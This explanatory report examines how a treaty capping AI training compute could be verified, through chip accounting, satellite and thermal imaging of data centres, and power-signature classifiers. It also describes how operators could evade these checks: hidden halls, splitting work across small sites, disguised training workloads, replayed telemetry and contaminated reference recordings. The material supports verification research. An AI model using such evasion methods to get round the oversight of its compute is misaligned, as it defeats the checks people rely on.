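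The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^24 FLOP in 38 days. A Chinese customer could stay within the rule's limit and still do a training run that the draft treaty would ban. The treaty's monitoring would have to cover much smaller rentals than the export rule does.

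The export rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, from the licence requirement, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Customer records might show that a Chinese online shop had rented 5,000 chips, but someone would still have to find out whether the chips were recommending products or training a language model to know if the exemption applied.

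The results of the chips' work may also leave the country where the chips are. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send a trained model with 100 billion weights (about 200 gigabytes) abroad in under three minutes. Text generated to train another model can be sent the same way. An operator could therefore report the correct address of every chip while the model trained on those chips was already running in another country.

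### Correct but incomplete: Iraq before 1991

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with declarations that left things out. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked and accounted for the nuclear material Iraq had declared, including reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. After the war, inspectors working under a United Nations resolution found that Iraq had also run a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of that work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited.

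Specialists in nuclear safeguards distinguish between a declaration's correctness (what it lists is true) and its completeness (it lists everything it should). The agency's routine work in Iraq had focused on correctness. It later began using more kinds of evidence, including samples that could reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. In 1997 its board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

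The equivalent at the imagined site would be the 5,000 extra chips in an unlisted hall. An inspector could find every declared chip in good order and still miss them.

Completeness is in some ways harder to check for chips than for uranium, because chips leave no traces once someone has moved them. But they come from very few factories and carry serial numbers, so a verifier with the factories' records could list every chip shipped, subtract those that operators had declared or could show they had destroyed, and look for the rest. Operators would have to provide evidence of destruction, because otherwise they could report missing chips as broken.

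This calculation needs records from every country that makes AI chips, including China. It also works poorly for chips sold before the records began. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing customs data with declared sites, since a surge of imports beyond what those sites need would point to an undeclared site. They acknowledge that older chips and local manufacture would weaken this check. Malaysia has taken a step towards collecting such data. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

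### Chips that nobody has accounted for

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China give some idea of how incomplete a list of the world's chips might be. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports figures from two Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and IFP. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports Epoch AI's estimate and shipments documented by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reports a more recent estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

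| Who made the estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | Smuggled into China in 2024 |
| IFP | 276,000 chips | An assumption for 2026: 4% of US chipmakers' planned production |
| Epoch AI | 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 |
| SemiAnalysis | Over 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware | Restricted hardware that had reached China by November 2026 |
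| C4ADS | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million | Shipments traced through trade records, 2023 to 2025 |

The estimates are in different units, and converting them can change how they compare. SemiAnalysis has not given a number of chips, but Tom's Hardware worked out from the chips' rated power alone that 1.5 gigawatts could mean about 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million of the newer B200s. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so 2.1 million of them would exceed the top of Epoch AI's range. However, the SemiAnalysis estimate covers almost a year more of shipments than Epoch AI's, and the number of chips would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts included power for cooling and the rest of the servers.

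Most of the chips included in these estimates have never been tied to a particular smuggling case. Astral Codex Ten gives the price of an H100 as $40,000, so 660,000 of them would cost about $26 billion. The shipments that C4ADS traced are a tiny part of that. In a much larger case, US prosecutors allege that a group diverted at least $510 million worth of servers to China within a few weeks in 2025, which would be about 2% of the $26 billion. Epoch AI's result therefore depends heavily on its assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected. C4ADS could find only what appeared in the records available to it, so its low total is weak evidence that there is little smuggling.

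Epoch AI's figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk included them when it estimated all the computing available to China, first from the supply of chips and then from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk was confident in that figure only to within a factor of ten. It named remote access and smuggling as the main unknowns. The agreement between the methods is encouraging, but a treaty verifier would need a far more precise total.

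A chip smuggled into China in breach of American law could still appear in a Chinese treaty declaration, with its correct serial number and address. The estimates are more relevant to how well the United States could check that declaration from its own information. Epoch AI's range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, so if China's declaration left out 13 sites the size of the imagined one, the American estimate might not reveal it. At an H100's rated power of 700 watts, the chips at each site would draw 70 megawatts, and each site would need buildings, a power supply and cooling equipment large enough to look for from the outside.

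## What can satellite images show about an AI data centre?

A hundred thousand H100s, with the servers and network equipment around them, turn about 145 megawatts of electricity into heat. The machinery that removes this heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute compiles its public database of AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation for power from the grid.

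Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 metres per pixel, show when builders cleared the land and put the roof on. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images at about 30 centimetres per pixel. A recent image at that resolution can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

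### From fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips in a chain of steps, starting with the cooling. An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and measures their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then gives the heat that each unit can remove. The next step converts cooling capacity to IT power, the electrical power that reaches the computers:

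IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling also removes from lighting and power supplies. If the cooling units at the imagined 100,000-chip site could remove 160 megawatts of heat and the overhead were 1.1, the IT power would be about 145 megawatts. To estimate the whole site's peak power, Epoch AI multiplies the IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others, which here gives 174 or 203 megawatts.

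The likely chip type comes from sales data, because no photograph shows what is in the racks. Epoch AI looks at who owns the building and when it began operating, and assumes that it holds the chips the owner was buying about three months earlier. A Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025, for example, would hold Nvidia B200s. The chip count follows:

chip count = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead).

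Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server as the AI chips. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the computing equipment outside those servers. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, and Nvidia's standard server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the server overhead is about 1.82. The imagined site then has

145,000,000 ÷ (700 × 1.82 × 1.14) ≈ 100,000 chips.

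For other chips, a last step multiplies the count by the chip's peak 8-bit speed and divides by the H100's, to give H100-equivalents.

The first step can be checked against a permit for Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimated their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The permit gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. At the standard industry conversions of 3 gallons per minute per cooling-tower ton and 4,396 watts per ton, that is 211.7 megawatts, less than 1% above the estimate.

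That is a very good match, but only for cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, its record for the site, gives each of the three finished buildings 79 megawatts of IT power. With an overhead of 1.2 or less, 210.5 megawatts of cooling would imply at least 175 megawatts of IT power. Spare towers could explain the difference. A count of towers gives the most heat a building can remove, and the computers inside may produce much less.

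### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If its estimate for the imagined site were 145 megawatts, the true value would probably be between 104 and 203 megawatts, with a one-in-five chance of falling outside that range. At 1.45 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the other equipment, the range corresponds to about 71,000 to 140,000 chips. This calculation would therefore not expose an operator who declared 100,000 chips and installed 105,000, or even 130,000.

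Even the factor of 1.4 may be somewhat optimistic. Epoch AI's model gave predictions between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison. But some of those figures were estimates, and Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit them, so the error could be larger at a new site. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

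The range of 71,000 to 140,000 also assumes that the analyst knows the chips are H100s. At Omaha, Epoch AI estimates that the first building has the computing capacity of 40,000 H100s and the third has that of 111,000, although both have 79 megawatts of IT power. The third building's figure is higher because Google was probably installing newer, more efficient TPUs by the time it opened. If Google put those TPUs in the first building, that building's computing capacity could nearly triple with no change to the roof.

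Some errors come from misreading the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water. The model then gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, ten times the IT power of the imagined site. The analysts noticed the mistake because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed one that made the site look only 50% too big.

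Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, even though each can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as companies pack more power into each building, but an operator with something to hide might still use it despite the inconvenience.

Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from sources that included company reports, the cooling and the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. American companies also have to apply for air-quality permits for their backup generators, and the applications often contain blueprints and the number of buildings planned. How much of this evidence a verifier could find in another country depends on what that country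 publishes.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

A Huawei campus in Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, is a harder case and more relevant to a treaty. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's capacity, mainly from satellite images.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers on their roofs, and one has no visible cooling equipment. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone probably holds few powerful AI chips and left it out of their analysis. Dense cooling therefore at least suggests dense computing, although Scher and Thiergart had thought satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others.

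The four remaining buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. As cross-checks, Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists only 170 megawatts as operating, because one of the four buildings had not opened and Epoch AI assumed that servers fill only about 76% of the racks. That occupancy rate, which lowered the total by almost a quarter, came from a report on the ground about the surrounding district.

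Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month lag, to estimate what the three open buildings contain. Their estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. If Huawei declared either 50,000 or 130,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, a verifier would have no good reason to object based on the images.

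The range also depends on the assumption that a Huawei site holds Huawei chips. That seems reasonable for Horinger, but an operator hiding smuggled chips would want outsiders to make the same assumption. Xataka cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as China's, so a hall full of them could do about 2.5 times as much computing with the same rooftop cooling.

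A fourfold range is precise enough for some questions. Cottier and Bye compared Horinger with Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, which SpaceX's AI division runs on the edge of Memphis, Tennessee. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Even at the top of the range it would have about an eighth, so it is safe to conclude that Huawei's site is much smaller.

### Checking announcements and permits

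The Federation of American Scientists' study used images for the more modest purpose of comparing what companies had said about their sites with what they had built. Its first case is a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced the project in October 2024 and promised 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. It said it had broken ground, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this.

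On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. Images from May and June show builders still covering the foundation layer with what are probably concrete slabs, and the steel appears to have been nearing completion only in August. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also originally promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it said an "initial project phase" would end in December 2026.

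The second case is xAI's original Colossus data centre in Memphis, which runs about 200,000 AI chips. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines to power the site. Photographs taken the following spring, from an aeroplane flight commissioned for the purpose, showed 35. The Federation argues that satellite images would have worked as well. After public complaints xAI began removing turbines, and in July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from that October showed 12 turbines.

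Turbines are unusually easy to check this way because they stand outdoors and the permit set a number that anyone could check by counting them in a photograph. Few of the rules proposed for AI can be checked by counting objects outdoors. A treaty that capped the number of cooling towers would be easy to verify by satellite, but counting towers would reveal little about how efficient the chips are or what they are computing.

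Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research AI computing power, had similarly argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking it, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from the images. The Federation of American Scientists agreed in its reply that ordinary satellite photographs cannot show chips or other indoor hardware, but said they can independently confirm visible construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

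The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Epoch AI's work since then has weakened the objection about power, at least for the maximum a site could use, although estimates of capacity can still be broad. Epoch AI calculated about 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, which has a published capacity of 300. The objection about chip type still stands, since Epoch AI gets the chip type from sales records. Uncertainty about power and chip type also makes the chip count uncertain. The Federation, for its part, concedes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch or following what happens in them once they are finished.

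### Is the site running?

A finished building may still be empty, so a verifier would want to know when the chips inside start working. Ordinary satellite photographs contain a few clues. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured "ghosts" in the image. Epoch AI used these ghosts to judge that three Horinger buildings were operating. In March 2026 it saw what looked like water vapour above some towers on the first building. It saw none above the second building, which still had a crane over it, and treated that building as not yet fully operational.

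Thermal cameras offer more direct evidence, because they record the heat surfaces give off rather than reflected sunlight. Wasil and colleagues saw infrared images as a promising way to find concealed data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature stays in a narrow range all day, since the chips and their cooling run continuously.

Much sharper thermal images have recently become available. The British company SatVu launched its HotSat-2 satellite on 30 March 2026 and put it into regular service on 29 June, according to SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*. The satellite can resolve details 3.5 metres across. SatVu tells investors in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that it can identify which substation units and cooling plants are active, and so detect when a site starts operating or when only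 part of it is drawing power.

These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and at least one is overstated. SatVu promises monitoring regardless of weather, but clouds block thermal infrared as well as visible light. The basic idea is still sound, and it could help a verifier with one of the four checks, for undeclared uses of known chips. If an operator declared a whole building idle but its cooling plant was hot on every satellite pass, the verifier would have reason to ask for an explanation.

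Thermal imaging would help much less if only 5,000 of the 100,000 chips were declared idle. Running those chips at full power would add at most about 7 megawatts of heat to a site that already produces 145. Detecting this would require measuring the site's heat to within 5%, which is far harder than telling whether a piece of equipment is on or off, as in SatVu's examples.

Exhaust gases can also reveal activity if a site burns its own fuel. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied the gas turbines that power Colossus 2 in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over North America every hour. Single measurements were too noisy, so they rotated them to align the wind directions, averaged them over two-week periods, and subtracted the pollution that Memphis had produced before the turbines arrived.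 To calibrate the result, they compared TEMPO's readings for seven American power plants with readings from sensors inside the plants. The satellite estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78, so they corrected for that.

Gauld and colleagues first detected the plant's plume in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. After February 2026, the average was 870 ± 165 kilograms an hour. The operator had a permit for 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls, and this average is about 19 times what the researchers would expect from those. The operator was still relying on temporary turbines, most of them without such controls. Emissions rose more slowly than the number of turbines, which the researchers take as a sign that only some of the turbines were running.

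Gauld and colleagues calculate that emissions at the permitted level would have been too faint for them to detect. A site with clean turbines or grid power could run at full capacity without producing a plume that TEMPO would detect, so a verifier using this method could miss it.

### Sites that nobody has found

All of these methods require knowing where the data centre is. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. That is up from 15% in November 2025, a figure 404 Media quoted from Epoch AI's website. The increase suggests that much of the capacity missing a year ago was missing only because nobody had added it yet. The database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and covers the United States more thoroughly than other countries.

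Epoch AI learns of most data centres from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and uses images to confirm them, so 46% is not the chance of finding a secret site. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts found them by searching images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognising buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI has also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centres near one that Meta was building. An operator hiding a site would not announce it and might avoid a familiar design.

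Smaller data centres are also harder to identify in satellite images. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of computing power. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that, a data centre's cooling equipment starts to look like that of an ordinary building.

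| Size of site | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very: only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Not very: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Hardly at all: 43% of US commercial buildings have packaged units of this kind |

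The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, the largest of which had 3.2. Four is a small number, and the sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. It is still plausible that larger sites are easier to recognise, because the kind of cooling equipment that is economical depends on a site's size.

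The 5,000 extra chips in a warehouse would need about 7 megawatts and so fall below the line. An operator could also divide all 100,000 chips among 20 such warehouses and train across them using low-communication methods such as DiLoCo, with some loss of efficiency. The draft treaty on superintelligence sets its monitoring threshold for clusters at 16 H100-equivalents, which is far too few for a satellite to pick out.

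A state that deliberately concealed a site could hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could rule it out with full confidence. Baker and colleagues say inspectors would struggle to find underwater data centres, for example. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for underground ones with the geophysical methods that intelligence agencies already use to detect digging.

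Satellite images are most useful for finding hidden sites when someone can follow them up. Baker and colleagues propose using them to choose suspect buildings for inspection. They also propose that inspectors check a data centre's design for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. Old images could help with this, because a satellite that passed over while the foundations were open may have recorded the outline of a hall the operator didn't declare. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that such images might also show how many rows of racks the builders had planned.

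### Same heat, different work

Even if thermal images showed that a declared data centre was running at full capacity, satellites would give a verifier no evidence of whether its chips were training a model or serving customers. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, whatever the chip is calculating. A megawatt used for training therefore warms the cooling water as much as a megawatt used to serve customers, and the heat leaves through the same towers.

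SatVu used a thermal image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, to show investors how it can tell when a data centre starts operating. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* identifies the site as a cryptocurrency mining operation, which does no AI work. The image shows that the machines are switched on, but not what they are computing.

Changes in a site's heat over the day might give a weak clue to whether it is training a model or serving customers. Customers use chatbots less at night, so a site that served only one region might cool down a little, while a long training run would keep going. But an operator can serve customers in several time zones, or fill quiet hours with other permitted work or with training. A satellite that passes overhead only occasionally would also have trouble detecting a daily pattern. Even a site that only runs inference could be contributing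 to training, by generating answers for a reinforcement learning run elsewhere.

Outsiders rely on people and documents to learn how particular sites are used. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia for at least 160,000 Huawei chips, and that it intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. If DeepSeek decided to train on the chips after they arrived, its cooling plant would look the same in satellite images. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* notes, based on a statement by the data-centre company VNET, that VNET's campus in the same region handles requests related to training. Huawei's documents about Horinger describe servers designed for both training and inference, so they don't show which of the two that site is used for.

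It is often just as uncertain who uses the chips. Epoch AI lists the chips at VNET's campus as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and calls its identification of Google DeepMind as the user at Omaha "speculative". AI companies rent computing from cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the details for a given site are often secret. Two tenants can also share one hall, where the same water and fans carry away their heat. Separating their workloads would take measurements much closer to the chips, starting with the electricity each rack draws.

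## Can power measurements reveal what a chip is doing?

A verifier who can enter the building can measure the power drawn by each rack or chip thousands of times a second. At that level of detail, power draw changes noticeably when a chip switches between kinds of work.

A chip calculates by switching transistors on and off, and every switch uses a little energy. Its power at any moment is therefore roughly

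power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead,

where the overhead is what the chip draws even when it is doing nothing. An idle H100 draws about 100 watts and a fully busy one about 700, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). In between, the draw depends on what is slowing the work down. Writing answers takes less power than reading prompts, because the arithmetic units spend much of the time waiting for memory.

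The arithmetic units also have little to do during the weight update in training, when the chip reads every weight and its gradient from memory and writes the new weight back. Power drops briefly during the update, and inference has no such dip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that training stood out most because of this update.

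A method for detecting training has to use the pattern of a chip's activity over time, because looking for chips that work hard would not be enough. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested 286 non-training set-ups on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training.

### Who controls the sensor

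| Sensor | What it records | Who controls it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own telemetry | Power, temperature, memory use and similar readings, about once a second | The operator, whose software collects the readings | The readings could be false |
| A probe on the chip's power cable | Current, hundreds of thousands or millions of times a second | The verifier | Someone has to install and guard the probes |
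| A meter on the building's supply | Total power, at least twice a second | The verifier | All the building's work is mixed into one signal |

Telemetry is the easiest option because Nvidia's chips already produce it, and collecting it doesn't slow them down. It also contains no prompts, weights or training data. But an operator that controls the software could invent readings, or replay old ones recorded while the chips were running inference as declared. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their results conditional on hardware that isn't yet ready to deploy. The verifier would need a tamper-proof way to read the values, a key in the chip to sign them, and protection for the program that analyses them.

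A chip's power readings seem accurate when nobody interferes with them. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with measurements from a smart plug at the wall. For ordinary work, each extra watt the chip reported corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall. Some attempts to disguise training made the computer's CPU work much harder, and the plug measured this extra power, which the chip's readings missed.

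An external probe avoids most of the trust problem because the operator cannot simply report a different number, though it can still alter the signal by changing what the chip does. The two later studies used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and responds to the magnetic field of a changing current. But the verifier needs physical access to the machines, and Gargiulo and Kulp think it would probably need a continuous presence on site.

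A probe that samples quickly may also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used physical signals of this kind to recover the design of neural networks, and even their weights. An operator would have good reason to object to such a probe near the chips running its best model. A slower probe might be easier to accept, and it may still be accurate enough. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut their sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%.

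### Teaching a classifier to recognise training

Both studies used a random forest, a classifier made up of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree puts a recording through a series of yes-or-no tests and votes on what kind of work the chip was doing. Researchers build the trees from recordings whose true label they know.

Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop's graphics chip to the B200. The runs included training, chatbots, image generation, cryptocurrency mining and film rendering. The researchers took nine readings a second from each chip and summarised each 30-second window in 166 figures, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell.

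The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of windows as training or not. It flagged 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. After learning from eight of the nine chip types, it was also over 99% accurate on undisguised work on the ninth, whichever type that was.

Even so, an honest operator of the 100,000-chip site would have about 3,060 chips flagged every half minute. That figure assumes the site's work is as hard to classify as the mixture in the study, which included many workloads that a commercial data centre would never run. The verifier could also lower the figure by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a window, but it would then miss more training.

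Gargiulo and Kulp measured a single chip, an Nvidia H200, in much more detail. They recorded its current 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings, ten for each workload. The workloads were inference and three forms of training for each of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, plus 25 kinds of non-AI work.

The classifier first decided whether a recording showed AI work, and then whether that work was training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models whose recordings it hadn't learned from, compared with 55% for guessing "training" every time. The inference recordings covered only the stage when a model reads text, not when it writes answers. Reading is the part of inference that loads a chip most like training, so this was a fairly hard test, but it left out much of what a chatbot does.

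Both pairs of researchers also tried to disguise training. In the table, an "unfamiliar" disguise is one they left out when they built the classifier.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Disguises tested | 20 families | 4 |
| Detection when unfamiliar | 92% on average, 43% for the hardest | At least 99% for three, 48% to 88% for the hardest |
| Detection when familiar | 100% | 86% to 100%, depending on the model |

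Gargiulo and Kulp raised the detection rate for their hardest disguise to at least 98% by adding a rule that checks for the weight update. They also found that the disguises made training 28% to 69% slower on four of the models. An operator that used them would therefore need more chips or more time.

The figures for unfamiliar disguises matter most to a verifier, because an operator planning to cheat would choose one the verifier hadn't thought of. The averages are encouraging, but the operator would also choose a disguise that was harder to detect than average. Both pairs of researchers invented the disguises themselves in a few months, while a government with a large budget could spend years looking for better ones.

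### Comparing a chip with its declaration

Scher and Thiergart suggested an alternative that needs no examples of cheating. Inspectors would get temporary access to the operator's chips and record their activity during the declared work. Later they would compare new activity with those recordings and flag any differences. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports what appears to be the first test of this kind of check with a sensor outside the chip.

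Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 for 23.4 hours, spread over several days. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and standing idle. Kimpson trained the software only on recordings of this work. The software then scored how unusual each new five-second window was, with a new window starting every second. The threshold was the score that 5% of windows in a separate recording of declared work exceeded. The monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows were over the threshold, so that a single odd window would not trigger it.

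On the test day, Kimpson inserted 192 training episodes, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, into periods of declared inference. The recording cut four short. The monitor detected the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds from the first training step. In 47 cases, an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detected only if the monitor had flagged few windows in the gaps between episodes, and left them out when calculating the delay.

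Across 8.8 hours of declared work that day, the signature check raised one false alarm, during the idle hours. A classifier that had learned from labelled examples of training on the same chip also detected all 188 episodes. It raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of declared inference and none in the idle hours. These numbers are too small to show that either approach is better.

The approaches differ more clearly in what an alarm means and in how they fail.

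| | Classifier | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns from | Examples of training and of other work | Recordings of the declared work only |
| What an alarm means | The activity resembles training | The activity differs from the declaration |
| Unfamiliar disguise | May pass as inference | Raises an alarm unless it closely resembles the declared work |
| Permitted work that is new | May be labelled correctly or not | Raises an alarm until inspectors record it |
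| Access needed beforehand | Possibly none to the operator's chips | Supervised recordings on the operator's chips |

Kimpson ran non-AI programs to show how the signature check differs from the training classifier. The signature check was in alarm for 99.8% of that time, correctly, because nobody had declared the programs. The classifier correctly raised no alarm, because the programs weren't training a model. An alarm from a signature check is therefore a reason to question the operator, not proof that anyone trained a model. The operator may have made a mistake or had a legitimate reason to depart from its declaration.

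A classifier trained on recordings from elsewhere can make mistakes that are hard to predict. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published recordings and tested them on the new recordings. The version trained on examples of disguised training caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The version trained without those examples wrongly flagged only 2.4% of prompt reading, but completely missed one of the three hidden runs. Some of these errors may come from the rebuilding, since the rebuilt classifier was 91% accurate on the original recordings, against 97% for Gargiulo and Kulp's own. Even so, a verifier relying on either version would have had no warning of which mistake to expect.

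### When the reference recording is wrong

A signature check depends entirely on its reference, the recordings of declared work that define what counts as normal. Kimpson tested what happens when the reference is incomplete or contaminated with recordings of training.

If inspectors never record one of the declared workloads, the check treats that workload as suspicious. When the reference lacked prompt reading, the check flagged all prompt reading. When the reference included only the writing of answers, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That many false alarms would make the monitor useless, but inspectors would notice the problem.

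Some errors are much harder to notice. Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings the software learned from, but kept them in the recording that set the threshold. With no idle periods to learn from, the software scored idling as very unusual, which raised the threshold so far that training fell below it. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of training, but it also raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

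Including training in the reference recording has the same effect. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 340 windows that set the threshold. The monitor could then no longer detect the hidden run that most resembled declared work. Since so little training was enough, inspectors would have to be certain of what the chip was doing throughout the recording. Inspectors who compare nuclear warheads with a reference warhead have the same difficulty, since they first have to establish that the reference is genuine.

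A verifier can test the monitor by running known training on the chip and checking that the monitor flags it. This would have exposed the error with the idle periods, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, but not the 90 seconds of contamination, because the monitor still flagged over 99%. The test training has to resemble whatever an operator might try to hide.

References also go out of date. In a small test, Kimpson took a reference from about four minutes of one day's inference. This reference flagged 11% of windows in the rest of that day's run and 29% of windows of the same declared work on other days. Recording over several days helped, and the full reference, which covered several sessions, flagged 0.6% of windows of answer writing on the test day.

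The declared work in this test was one model running on one chip. The model had 168 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. A commercial site may serve dozens of models, with traffic that changes by the hour, and update its software every few days. Inspectors would have to record each kind of work, and Kimpson did not test how the number of recordings or false alarms would grow.

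### From one false alarm to 11,000 an hour

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is manageable for a single chip. If every chip at the imagined site had its own monitor with the same rate, the verifier would receive

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour,

or about three a second. No team of inspectors could investigate them individually.

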